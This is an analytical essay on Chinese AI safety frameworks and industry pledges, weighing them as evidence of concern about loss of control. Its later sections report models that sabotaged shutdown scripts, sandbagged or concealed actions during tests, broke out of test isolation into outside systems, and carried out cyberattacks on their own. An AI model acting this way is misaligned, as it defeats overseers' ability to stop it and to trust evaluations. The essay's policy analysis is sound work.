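# Chinese Government and Industry AI Safety Commitments as Evidence of Concern about Frontier Risk

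## What are these documents, and what could they be signals of?

Since 2024, a Chinese standards committee and some Chinese AI companies have issued or signed documents about AI safety. Parts of these documents concern the most extreme dangers researchers associate with advanced AI, such as models that help someone build a biological weapon or systems that people can no longer switch off. Analysts outside China study the documents as evidence of whether China takes such dangers seriously.

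*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) counts China as one of the two most important countries for building the most capable models, so an international safety rule that China ignored would fail to cover much of that work. In February 2025, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as the country's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and others. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* asked whether CnAISDA is a serious national commitment or mostly talk, and people ask the same about the documents.

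The documents come in two families. A standards committee under government supervision writes frameworks, and companies sign pledges. Five texts matter most:

- May 2024: the Seoul commitments, in full the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Of the 16 original signatories one, Zhipu, was Chinese. Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported.
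- September 2024: framework 1.0, in full TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). TC260 is the standards committee.
- December 2024: the AIIA commitments, in full the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), with 17 Chinese companies as first signatories.
- September 2025: framework 2.0, a more detailed edition with a new scheme for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from the European standardization expert's office in China.
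- September 2026: framework 3.0, in full TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), with much new material on AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks rather than just answer questions.

### Who stands behind them

The frameworks come from the part of the Chinese state that polices the internet. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of the internet, data and AI, leads it. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese institutions whose work resembles that of foreign AI safety institutes, describes the CAC as the country's primary online censorship office, with a second role as AI regulator. Companies need a CAC review before they can offer generative AI products to the public. According to the survey, the CAC would probably make the decision if China ever blocked a model over safety concerns.

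TC260, or National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, the national standards body, but in practice the CAC guides its work on the frameworks. According to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a release notice from the state news agency Xinhua, TC260 drafted the third edition under CAC guidance with specialist bodies (including a CAC data centre), research institutes and companies.

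Chinese state media often attribute the frameworks to the government rather than to TC260, the standards committee. *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (China Daily, 2026) credits "the Chinese government" with issuing framework 3.0, and *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) credits the government with drafting framework 2.0. This is defensible, since the committee is an arm of the state. But the third edition's cover names only TC260, which drafts alongside companies and is far removed from the Politburo.

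The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) commitments come from the industrial side of the state. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank within the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, leads the alliance, whose members include companies and universities. Yu Xiaohui is both president of CAICT and secretary-general of the AIIA (Secrss, 2025). The signatories describe the commitments as industry self-regulation, but a ministry's think tank organised them. Singer thinks this backing gives the commitments particular weight, and points out that an earlier AIIA pledge, from 2019 and 2020, contributed to binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

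No Chinese government body backs the Seoul commitments. The British and South Korean governments organized them and approached Chinese companies directly. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* notes that 27 countries and the European Union, but not China, agreed to a ministerial statement on severe AI risks at the same summit.

### How much force each text has

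Foreign coverage sometimes treats any official-looking Chinese document as "China's AI rules". China has no single AI law, as DLA Piper's *AI Laws of the World* (2026) explains. It has a patchwork of laws, regulations and standards, and below those a large volume of guidance. From strongest to weakest:

| Kind of text | Whom it binds | An example in AI | Which of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Everyone within its scope | Cybersecurity Law | None |
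| Regulation | Everyone within its scope | Interim measures on generative AI services (August 2023) | None |
| Mandatory standard | Everyone within its scope | Labelling of AI-generated content (September 2025) | None |
| Recommended standard | Nobody, though the state encourages its use | Draft standard on classifying AI applications | None |
| Non-binding framework | Nobody | TC260's frameworks | Frameworks 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 |
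| Voluntary pledge | The signatories, on their honour | Company safety commitments | Seoul and AIIA commitments |

All five are in the bottom two rows. The frameworks rank above the pledges because a state body, TC260, issues them, although only the pledges contain promises that companies made in their own names.

Article 2 of the National People's Congress Standing Committee's Standardization Law (*中华人民共和国标准化法*, 2017) separates mandatory standards from recommended ones. Companies must follow mandatory standards, but the state only "encourages adoption" of recommended ones, in AppInChina's translation. TC260 drafts national standards but also issues practice guides, which the law firm Morrison Foerster classes as guidance rather than binding regulation, so the committee's name on a cover does not establish a document's legal status.

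In practice, the line between binding and non-binding documents is blurred. According to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*, regulators frequently use recommended standards as the benchmark for judging whether a company has complied with binding law. They could use the frameworks in a similar way. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng agreed that framework 3.0 is not mandatory but called it a ruler that regulators can hold up against companies. Wen was describing how officials could use the document and gave no example of one doing so.

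A document's rank can also affect what its drafters are willing to put in it. In February 2024 TC260 issued technical guidance on testing generative AI that encouraged companies to think about "long-term risks", including AI systems that deceive people or improve themselves. The committee then began turning the guidance into a national standard, a more authoritative text, and according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts* the draft for comment left the long-term risks out. This is only one case, but it gives readers a reason to check a document's rank before giving much weight to a sentence in it.

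### Frontier risk, loss of control and the word anquan

Frontier risk is the risk of very large harm from the most capable AI models, through misuse (for example in weapons or cyberattacks) or loss of control. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study of CnAISDA, uses the term for catastrophic risks that people associate with the most advanced systems. Its examples include help with making dangerous pathogens and attacks on critical infrastructure. Bias, privacy violations and false answers are also AI risks, and Chinese documents devote many pages to them, but they are not frontier risks.

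Loss of control means a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The Chinese word for it, *shikong* (失控), also describes everyday events such as a car skidding off the road. In framework 3.0, TC260 uses the word both for a single malfunctioning robot in a group, for instance in a warehouse, and in the heading of a principle about keeping AI under human control at all times, so a search for it will find both uses.

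Self-replication means an AI system making working copies of itself without being told to. Researchers usually discuss it together with loss of control because shutting down one machine does little good if the model is already running on another.

The hardest word to interpret is *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI". The same Chinese text could be translated with "security" instead, which would suggest a different policy. "Safety" suggests checking whether a model might do something dangerous, while "security" sounds more like protecting the state and its networks from hackers, hostile content and foreign pressure. The official translators chose "safety", though they had used "security" in some earlier documents. Concordia AI, a social enterprise working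 on AI safety, noted the change in *AI Safety in China*. When CAICT and its partners updated the AIIA commitments in July 2025, they translated *anquan* as "Security and Safety" in the new text's English title.

"Controllable" has the same problem. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites the China scholar Matt Sheehan's finding that when the Party spoke of making AI *anquan*, reliable and controllable, it historically meant national security and sovereign control over the technology more than the technical safety of the systems. TC260 still uses the older sense in framework 3.0, which lists foreign countries cutting off the supply of chips and software as an *anquan* risk. A few paragraphs earlier, under the same broad heading of inherent *anquan* risks, it lists models that refuse to shut down. We can therefore learn almost nothing about concern about frontier risk by counting how often *anquan*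 appears in a Chinese document.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Even if the translation is right and the passage does concern loss of control, it could still be what political scientists call cheap talk, a message that the sender loses nothing by sending or by going back on. The underlying problem, according to *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, is that people cannot credibly reveal what they privately know or intend when everyone else knows they have a reason to mislead.

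The Chinese government has a motive besides fear of AI. Singer and colleagues judge that it supports CnAISDA probably mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions of AI. A government with that aim would approve of paragraphs expressing concern about loss of control whether or not any senior official was worried.

Suppose, for illustration, that a government truly worried about frontier risk would publish such a paragraph 90 percent of the time, and one that only wants to look responsible would do so 80 percent of the time. A reader who starts at even odds between the two should move only to about 53 percent for real worry after seeing the paragraph. Suppose also that the worried government would take a step that requires sacrifice 50 percent of the time, and the other government only 10 percent of the time. Seeing that step should move the same reader from even odds to about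 83 percent.

The expensive step is a costly signal: a statement or act that a party would be unlikely to make unless it meant it, because it carries a price. In a 2023 brief for CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the idea to AI. The price can be political, reputational or monetary, and they distinguish four ways in which a sender might come to pay it:

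- Tying hands: the sender makes a public commitment and suffers if it backs down. Examples are national policy statements, votes in international bodies and promises to test models.
- Sunk costs: the sender bears the price from the start, as with licensing requirements for algorithms or big investments in testing facilities.
- Installment costs: the price falls due in the future, as with sustained verification of AI systems or accounting for the chips in data centres.
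- Reducible costs: the sender pays up front but can earn the money back depending on what it does later. Investment in models whose workings people can interpret is one example.

Under this scheme, the five texts are attempts at tying hands, if they are costly signals at all, because none of them involves building a testing facility or opening a data centre to inspectors. How much each text binds its sender depends on whether outsiders could tell if the sender broke its word. The Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, so anyone could check at that point which of them had done so. The AIIA signatories set no such deadline. TC260's frameworks consist of risks and suggested measures, which a company can ignore without breaking any promise.

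A costly signal may also reflect concern about something other than frontier risk. The CAC's review of generative AI products resembles the licensing in the CSET brief, and it takes companies considerable time and effort. Because the CAC is a censorship office, that effort is good evidence that the state cares about what chatbots tell the public, but much weaker evidence that it cares about models escaping human control.

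### Four things a text might show

People who ask whether China is "serious" about AI safety may have quite different things in mind. A passage on loss of control could be evidence for any of these claims:

1. The people who drafted it know about the risk.
2. China's leaders worry about the risk.
3. The Chinese state will act on it, with rules, money or enforcement.
4. China would accept limits on its own AI together with other countries.

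The first claim is easy to establish. TC260's framework 3.0 describes models that were ordered to shut down and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script so they could continue their task. TC260 could not have written that passage without following the research, but the passage doesn't show whether anyone on the Politburo has read it. Better evidence for the second claim is what leaders say and what they focus on. For the third, it is binding rules and what happens to companies that break them, and for the fourth, it is how China behaves in negotiations.

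A claim on this list can be true even if the one before or after it is false. A government can act on a risk that its leaders hardly think about, because some ministry wants the work. It can also worry a great deal and still refuse any shared limit, because it expects the other side to cheat. Companies and governments in the same country can also differ. At the Seoul summit, Zhipu agreed that in the extreme it would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep within bounds, while the Chinese government did not join the ministerial statement. Singer and colleagues find a similar split around CnAISDA, whose experts appear to be genuinely concerned about catastrophe, while its backers in the leadership have put economic growth first.

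AI safety thinkers divide loosely into two camps over how much weight to give these documents. Hawks see China mainly as a rival to outpace. They most fear trusting statements that China can make without giving anything up, slowing down, and losing the lead to a government that never meant them. Cooperation advocates see China as a necessary partner in reducing risk, since an AI system that escaped human control in Hangzhou would soon endanger other countries too. They fear dismissing a real opening for cooperation because it was written in the bureaucratic language of technical standards. People in both camps can believe that AI might kill everyone.

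## What do the three government frameworks say about loss of control and self-replication?

TC260 organizes all three editions of its framework the same way. It states its principles, sorts AI risks into categories, proposes technical countermeasures, adds measures for government and industry, and ends with guidelines for people who build and use AI systems. In its release notice for framework 3.0, Xinhua says the new edition continues this "core logic" of classifying risks, answering them with technology and governing them comprehensively. This structure lets us examine which category TC260 chose for loss of control, which countermeasure it proposed and how much space it gave the subject, as well as how it worded the passages.

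### Framework 1.0: the last of 26 risks

TC260 published framework 1.0 on 9 September 2024. The official English version lists 26 risks. Half are "inherent" risks, meaning faults in the technology itself, such as biased algorithms or poisoned training data. The other half are application risks, meaning harms from using or misusing AI. Loss of control is last on the list. TC260 classed it as an ethical risk, listed after discrimination and a broad concern that AI could upset the social order, including people's views on employment, fertility and education.

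The entry is a single 32-word sentence under the heading "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". TC260 writes that "there is a risk of AI autonomously acquiring external resources", then lists self-replication, self-awareness, a search for external power and an attempt "to seize control from humans". TC260 names only the fast development of AI as a cause, gives no example and doesn't explain how one step would lead to the next.

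The heading places all of this in the future, and the English translation may have lost a second hedge. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, TC260 wrote that such a future "could not be ruled out". This is weaker than "there is a risk", because even very unlikely events can rarely be ruled out. China Daily's English translation of the same sentence in framework 2.0 also has "cannot be excluded", so it is safer to assume the weaker meaning for both editions.

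The list also puts self-awareness alongside acquiring resources and self-replication, which are behaviours that researchers can test for. Self-awareness is a much less clear concept, and an AI system could escape human control without it. Computer worms have copied themselves across networks for decades without being aware of anything. A reader who thinks conscious machines are a fantasy might dismiss the whole sentence because it mentions self-awareness, and miss the parts that don't depend on it.

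At the end of framework 1.0, TC260 matches every risk to countermeasures in a table. The only technical measure it gives for loss of control is that AI systems in key sectors, such as government departments, critical infrastructure and health, should have "high-efficient emergency management and control measures". TC260 prescribes the same measure for the risk that AI upsets the social order. The measure fits loss of control badly, because emergency controls at a hospital or a power company would not stop a model that began copying itself from its developer's servers.

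In the same edition, the committee is more precise about weapons than about AI seizing control. It describes how AI might let non-experts design, synthesize, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It asks developers to keep sensitive data on such weapons out of the training material, to cut features that people might abuse, and to trace what customers use their systems for. These measures apply from training to sale. The committee had evidently thought about how this kind of misuse would happen, but its sentence on AI seizing control shows little sign of similar thought.

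Several other measures in framework 1.0 would help against loss of control, although TC260 doesn't connect them to it. TC260 recommends that developers test models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and be able to return a commercial product to an earlier version. It also recommends that users in key sectors keep AI systems under human control and be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. Finally, it proposes that the authorities register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass "a certain threshold". Registration comes closest to addressing frontier risk because it would identify the most capable models whatever their purpose, but TC260 didn't say where the threshold should be.

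### Framework 2.0: a leap in intelligence and a stop button

Framework 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) puts the number of risks at nearly thirty, so the list had hardly grown. According to SESEC, the main structural change was a third category, derivative risks, for the effects of large-scale AI adoption on society and the environment. TC260 moved loss of control into this category, which also covers job losses, data centres' use of electricity, land and water, and users' emotional dependence on chatbots.

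Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* wrongly credits framework 1.0 with all three categories. The text of 1.0 has only two, which matches the CCTV interview excerpted by China Daily, in which Wen Yuheng dates the derivative risks to the second edition.

TC260 kept the sentence on loss of control and made it more dramatic. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes TC260 as writing that AI may experience "sudden, beyond-expectation 'leaps' in intelligence". The sentence then repeats the list from the first edition: acquiring resources, self-replication, self-awareness, seeking power and vying with humanity for control.

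In framework 1.0 the danger grows with the general progress of the technology, so regulators could hope to see it coming and tighten the rules in time. A sudden leap would leave them no such time. Developers might find a model harmless in the spring and be unable to control its successor in the autumn, with no intermediate model in which to spot the danger. AI safety researchers, who often call such a jump a "fast takeoff", have long argued about how likely it is. TC260 included the possibility without saying how likely it was.

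In the preface, TC260 describes the previous year's AI breakthroughs as "beyond expectation", and mentions high-performance reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before they answer) and cheap, lightweight open-source models. It uses nearly the same phrase for the leap it fears. A natural guess is that the drafters were extrapolating from their own surprise.

In December 2024, after framework 1.0 had appeared, researchers at Fudan University reported that open models had replicated themselves. But TC260 still treated self-replication as a future possibility in framework 2.0.

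Loss of control also became one of the framework's principles, a year after appearing in the last line of a list. The first edition had four principles, about being inclusive and prudent, reacting quickly, combining technology with management, and cooperating openly. TC260 added a fifth, which The Straits Times translates as "trusted application, preventing loss of control". It also added an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI, and Sheehan and Singer note that human control comes first among them. Under the appendix, developers should build in a system of human control at critical stages so that people "retain the final decision-making authority". A new principle is still only a statement, but it suggests more concern than another listed risk would, because the framework has far fewer principles than risks.

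#### Circuit breakers and one-click control

The new countermeasures fit the risk better than hospital emergency plans did. For "extreme situations", TC260 suggests "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control". In ordinary engineering, a circuit breaker cuts the power automatically when something exceeds a limit, while one-click control lets a person intervene with a single action. AI systems can work much faster than their supervisors, so it makes sense to want both.

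However, these tools work only if the system doesn't prevent people from stopping it. An ordinary machine won't resist, but a capable AI model may, depending on how its developers trained it and what it can access. A stop button is of little use if the model can rewrite the code that makes the button work, which TC260 described models doing a year later.

#### Weapons knowledge and open models

In framework 2.0, TC260 also uses the phrase "loss of control" for weapons, in an entry about loss of control over "knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Here it means that the authorities lose control of the knowledge, which can happen even when the AI system is obedient. This is frontier risk through misuse, not the scenario in which AI competes with people for power.

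The entry is more specific than its predecessor. In Jiang's quotation, TC260 describes two ways a model can come to give such help, either of which extremists or terrorists could use. The model's very broad training data may include basic knowledge about these weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, which lets them look up documents while answering and draw on material that was never in the training data.

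One countermeasure that Sheehan and Singer cite is excluding sensitive weapons data from training. TC260 had already recommended this in framework 1.0, in almost the same English words. The committee had improved its account of the danger but kept the old countermeasure, which does not address retrieval because retrieval happens after training.

The entries on open-source models, which anyone can download, alter and run on their own machines, are a bigger departure. In framework 1.0, TC260 had recommended releasing AI technology under open-source terms to make the supply chain more secure, and had listed no risk specific to it. Now it warned that flaws in an open model spread to every product built on it, and that open models would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open models.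 They are less impressed by the countermeasure, which is to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread. An assessment may find a flaw, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

This was an awkward subject for TC260 to raise, because Chinese developers release many of the best open models. It would have been easier to write only about science-fiction scenarios, which don't reflect badly on anyone's current products.

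#### Three factors, five grades

In framework 1.0, TC260 called for grading AI systems by risk but did not explain how. Framework 2.0 grades them by application scenario (what people use the system for), level of intelligence, and scale of use. SESEC reports that regulators are to use these factors to assign one of five grades, from low risk to "extremely serious risk". Systems with higher grades should have stricter safety measures. Sheehan and Singer find the scheme rather high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and TC260 left it to each sector's regulators to adapt it.

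The scheme works well for medical software. A tool that suggests appointment times in one clinic should get a low grade, and one that recommends treatments in thousands of hospitals should get a high one. It is less suitable for loss of control. Suppose a company has trained a model that can break into computer networks on its own, but has not released it. The model's intelligence is high, but it has no customers or application scenario yet. Depending on how a regulator combines these factors, the model might get a low grade just when it could do the most unexpected damage inside the company.

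### Framework 3.0: from forecasts to reports

TC260 released the third edition of the framework on 14 September 2026. It has 48 pages of Chinese text, followed by an English version. It lists 17 inherent risks, up from 13 in the first edition, and adds headings for AI agents and for embodied AI (robots and other systems with physical bodies), with four risks under each. Counting the cyberattack entries that come next, the list is already longer than the first edition's entire list.

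#### Self-improvement and catastrophic risk

In the preface, TC260 writes that AI has already shown a self-accelerating trend, in which models and algorithms learn and optimize on their own and improve themselves recursively. Recursive improvement means that AI helps to make better AI, which is then better at making the next version. If each round takes less time than the one before, progress could become very fast without any single breakthrough. This could explain the sudden leap that framework 2.0 mentions without giving a cause.

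TC260 states the trend as a fact, using a Chinese verb that means "has already appeared" (*yi xianxian*, 已显现), but leaves open whether the speed and direction of the technology will go beyond what people can foresee and control. It says this question deserves attention and vigilance. That is a weak countermeasure, but the passage is in the preface, and TC260 puts its countermeasures elsewhere.

In the opening statement of its principles, TC260 calls for actively studying shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, but it doesn't define a catastrophe or propose a norm. Nothing similar appears in the eleven lines that open the principles of framework 1.0. Those lines did mention safeguarding national sovereignty, security and development interests, which the new opening statement leaves out, though national security still comes up directly below it. A separate principle on international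 cooperation mentions the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Geopolitechs expected to represent China and its allies internationally, but TC260 doesn't assign it to write these norms.

The first principle also changed in a smaller way. In framework 1.0, TC260 promised timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. By framework 3.0, the list also includes risks to human survival and development. That puts extinction, at least in principle, among the risks the state should act on.

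TC260 also keeps the principle on preventing loss of control. Its example of what to prevent is now runaway behaviour by agents, and it asks for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response so that AI always remains under human control.

#### The boxed reports

The most concrete passage on loss of control is an entry titled "behaviour deviates from expectations", which appears among the inherent risks of models rather than in the preface or principles. TC260 writes that, to complete a task, a model may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorization, and get around safety protections. It may even deceive the people testing it, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

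Below the entry is a box with reports of such behaviour. Besides the models that sabotaged their own shutdown scripts, TC260 describes two kinds of case:

- Some models noticed that they were in a test. They then performed worse on purpose or covered up what they had done, in order to get a more favourable evaluation.
- Some models wanted a better test score and exploited weaknesses in the test environment. They broke out of the isolation meant to contain them and intruded into real systems outside.

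TC260 attributes the box to industry reports and names no company or model. It refers to "individual" models, so it isn't claiming that most models do this. The breakouts resemble two events from the summer of 2026 that The Straits Times mentions. In July, escaped OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and in August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. If TC260 had these events in mind, the box covers both Chinese and American models.

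TC260 concludes that such behaviour challenges people's ability to control and interrupt AI systems and makes safety evaluations less reliable. Both problems weaken the tools in framework 2.0. One-click control works only if the model can be interrupted. The grading scheme depends on accurately measuring a system's intelligence, and a model that underperforms on purpose will get too low a grade. Two of the three kinds of case in the box also come from testing before any wide release, the stage that a scheme based on application and scale covers worst.

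#### A danger without self-awareness

In the first two editions' scenario, AI becomes self-aware, seeks power and becomes humanity's rival. The third edition describes a different way control might fail, in which models are only trying to finish a task or do well on a test and treat shutdown commands or sandbox restrictions as obstacles.

TC260 makes the same point about cyberattacks. An agent with a legitimate goal may overstep the rules, decide on its own to attack and carry out the attack, in a severe case causing a large-scale incident without warning. In a second box, TC260 writes that advanced models in research and tests had repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks by themselves, broken the limits of their test environments and connected to outside networks. This kind of risk doesn't require anyone to order an attack or the model to resent anyone. It is much closer to what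 AI safety researchers worry about than a machine becoming conscious, and engineers can look for it in a laboratory.

TC260 now treats misbehaviour by models as a technical fault, alongside false answers and malicious prompts. That makes it the responsibility of the people who build the models, whereas nobody in particular is responsible for a derivative risk to society. The classification fits TC260's suggestion that the fault may arise because developers align a model insufficiently during training, so that it never properly learns the safety rules.

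The same entry covers open and closed models. People can remove or weaken the safety mechanisms of an open model, and its developer cannot repair every copy. With closed models, which the leading American companies sell, the developer alone designs the safety rules, and outsiders can hardly check them. The interviewer for CCTV News said that framework 3.0 also lists prohibited acts for people who download and use open models, and called these red lines. The framework is not binding, so these red lines are only advisory.

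#### The appendix on agents

The longest appendix, a risk management framework for agents, takes up nine of the Chinese version's 48 pages, or almost a fifth. The principles for trustworthy AI take up two. Framework 1.0 had one sentence on loss of control in 27 pages. The appendix covers agents, though, so its nine pages are not necessarily all about loss of control.

But "agent risk" is a broad category. TC260's four risks for agents include stolen credentials and excessive permissions, misunderstood or hijacked goals, poisoned tools, and corrupted or leaked memories. In many of these cases an outside attacker causes the trouble, as one would expect from a cybersecurity committee. The measures against these risks overlap with those against loss of control, because an agent with few permissions can do less harm whether a hacker or its own reasoning causes it to misbehave. A company that limits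 permissions to keep hackers out therefore gets some protection against loss of control, even if it never considered that risk.

### What moved from possibility to report

| Edition | What TC260 describes | Speculative or observed | Countermeasure | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | AI acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seizes control | Speculative | Emergency controls in key sectors | Ethical risks, last of 26 |
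| 2.0 (2025) | The same, after a sudden leap in intelligence | Speculative | Circuit breakers, one-click control, final decisions by humans | Derivative risks, plus a new principle and the top of an appendix |
| 3.0 (2026) | AI improves itself recursively | Trend observed, outcome open | Attention and vigilance | Preface |
| 3.0 (2026) | Models resist shutdown, hide abilities and break isolation | Observed, according to industry reports | Laws, monitoring, warnings and emergency response | Inherent risks of models |
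| 3.0 (2026) | Agents carry out cyberattacks on their own | Observed in research and tests | Laws, monitoring, warnings and emergency response | Application risks |
| 3.0 (2026) | AI escapes human control | Speculative | A short section of safeguards for all derivative risks | Derivative risks |

The old forecast and the new reports overlap most clearly on the first item on the 2024 list, AI autonomously acquiring outside resources. In framework 3.0, TC260 describes models that broke into outside systems, which is one way to acquire such resources. Resistance to shutdown and deception of evaluators were not on the 2024 list and first appeared in the framework as things that had already happened.

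TC260 has not moved self-awareness or a contest with humanity for control in the same way, and self-replication is not among the behaviours in the first box. Framework 3.0's introduction to its risk categories still lists escape from human control as a derivative risk that "may even" occur. The committee discusses the loss-of-control scenario and the reported misbehaviour in separate chapters and never claims that one will lead to the other.

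A drafter who followed AI news could hardly have left the reports out in September 2026, so their inclusion is weak evidence of alarm. The sentence in framework 1.0 is vaguer and comes with a weaker countermeasure, but TC260 wrote it without pressure from a string of public incidents.

### Innovation as the first priority

In the same sentence that calls for norms on catastrophic risk, TC260 names promoting AI innovation as the "first priority". It describes preventing risks as the "starting point" and the goal. This wording has hardly changed since 2024, when the second line of the principles was "prioritize the innovative development of AI" and the third was about preventing risk. TC260 evidently doesn't think it has to choose between the two. The principles don't help an official who does have to choose, for example when a model is very useful but its developer can't show that it will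 accept shutdown.

The first principle in framework 3.0 leans towards leniency. TC260 wants regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out new products under supervision and with room for mistakes. It also asks regulators to hold a strict safety bottom line, but does not say which test results would put a model below it.

All three editions also list foreign export controls among the inherent risks. In the English version of framework 1.0, TC260 accuses "certain countries" of maliciously disrupting the global AI supply chain. In the third edition, it calls the danger of being cut off prominent and adds services to the chips, software and tools that China might lose. TC260 sees US restrictions on chip exports, which are partly meant to slow China's progress on the most capable models, as a threat to *anquan*.

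The official announcements give loss of control less prominence than the frameworks themselves do. Xinhua's notice on framework 3.0 mentions neither catastrophic risk nor models that resist shutdown, and the CAC's statement on framework 2.0, which Geopolitechs translated, leaves out the leap in intelligence and the new principle. Both notices are short and use the word "controllable", but neither mentions that the frameworks discuss AI competing with humanity for control.

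## Who wrote the frameworks, for whom, and did binding rules follow?

The official announcements mention loss of control only briefly, but they name the drafters. For framework 2.0, the CAC credited CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency centre, whose everyday work is handling cyberattacks. According to Geopolitechs' translation of the notice, CNCERT/CC brought together AI institutions, research institutes and companies to write the text under CAC guidance, and the CAC calls it a technical document of TC260. Sheehan and Singer describe CNCERT/CC and TC260 as joint publishers, both under the CAC.

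Xinhua's notice on framework 3.0 names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a think tank attached to the CAC, and the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre as drafters. It doesn't mention CNCERT/CC, but the list is open-ended, so CNCERT/CC may still have taken part. Either way, the named drafters are internet-policy and cybersecurity organizations that answer to the same regulator.

### What the authorship tells us

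Many organizations outside the CAC contributed. According to Sheehan and Singer, the acknowledgements in framework 2.0 include China's most influential government-adjacent technical organizations, leading laboratories, universities, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei.

Another TC260 text, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft guide on the security of AI applications, shows the makeup of such a group in detail. Its listed drafters include CNCERT/CC, the CAC's data centre, two of the big state banks, information centres of the health and education ministries, and companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi and Ant Group. The individual drafters include a Wang Zhiwei, apparently the division head at the CAC's data centre who explained framework 3.0 to CCTV News eight months later.

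A company that sells AI models has no obvious reason to want an official text about such models competing with humanity for control. Alibaba also releases open models, which framework 2.0 warns about. At the very least, these companies either didn't try to keep the passages out or failed to. But an acknowledgement doesn't show who wrote which sentence, or whether Huawei's representative had any view on self-replication. One persistent researcher could have supplied the entry on loss of control, and everyone else could have let it pass because the document wasn't binding.

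Geopolitechs describes the drafting of framework 1.0 as a consensus-driven process that gathered input from across the AI community. Such a process tends to produce a text that nobody strongly objects to, which reveals little about what anyone considers urgent. The authorship is therefore good evidence that Chinese AI experts regard loss of control as a respectable subject, but weaker evidence that most of them worry about it.

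The CAC's approval is weaker evidence of the leadership's views. The CAC is both a state regulator and the office of the Communist Party's commission on cyberspace, so its approval means more than an ordinary standards committee's, but regulators routinely approve technical documents.

The wording of TC260's framework 3.0 has one link to China's top leadership. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for "systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). The framework uses almost the same list in its principle on preventing loss of control. The drafters evidently thought Xi's general phrase covered loss of control, or that using it would protect the passage from critics. In either case, the similarity doesn't show what Xi had in mind.

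### How Chinese experts read the frameworks

Chinese regulators often accompany a new document with commentaries by outside experts. Two commentaries on framework 2.0 put loss of control near the centre.

Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who specializes in cybersecurity, wrote one of them in Chinese. Sheehan and Singer report that Hong considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the edition's most important updates. In their translation, Hong wrote that it had brought existential risks, such as AI being used to develop weapons of mass destruction or evolving uncontrollable behaviour, "into policy considerations". According to Jiang, Hong also wrote that the new principle must guard against runaway risks to human survival and keep AI firmly under human control.

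The other commentary, by Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, appeared on the CAC's website. Wang wrote that the framework's core objective had evolved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. In Jiang's summary, Wang called this a "major leap" in the logic of governance. Wang also named national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity as the three bottom lines that the framework defends.

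The CAC decides what goes on its website, so it was at least comfortable publishing a reading that treats human survival as part of AI policy. If it had found the subject embarrassing, it could have picked an expert who wrote about deepfakes instead. Wang's commentary is therefore somewhat better evidence about the CAC than Hong's, although the CAC can publish an expert's opinion without adopting it.

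Wang's employer is a reason for caution. Two months before framework 2.0 came out, the Shanghai laboratory where Wang works and Concordia AI published a risk management framework for developers, with "red lines" that can trigger restrictions on a model's development or release. Zhang and colleagues note that it has detailed thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. Wang was therefore more likely than most readers to notice these subjects in a government text.

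Commentaries of this kind also tend to praise the document. Hong commended framework 2.0 for aligning its labelling measures with American and European practice and for offering a "China solution" to global AI governance. Even sincere experts may have little influence. Geopolitechs observes that Chinese academics still debate AI governance intensely, but the government has become more cautious and many of these debates seem to have little effect on policy. Sheehan and Singer use the explainers mainly to learn how influential scholars interpret the document, and warn that the explainers are an imperfect guide to future regulation.

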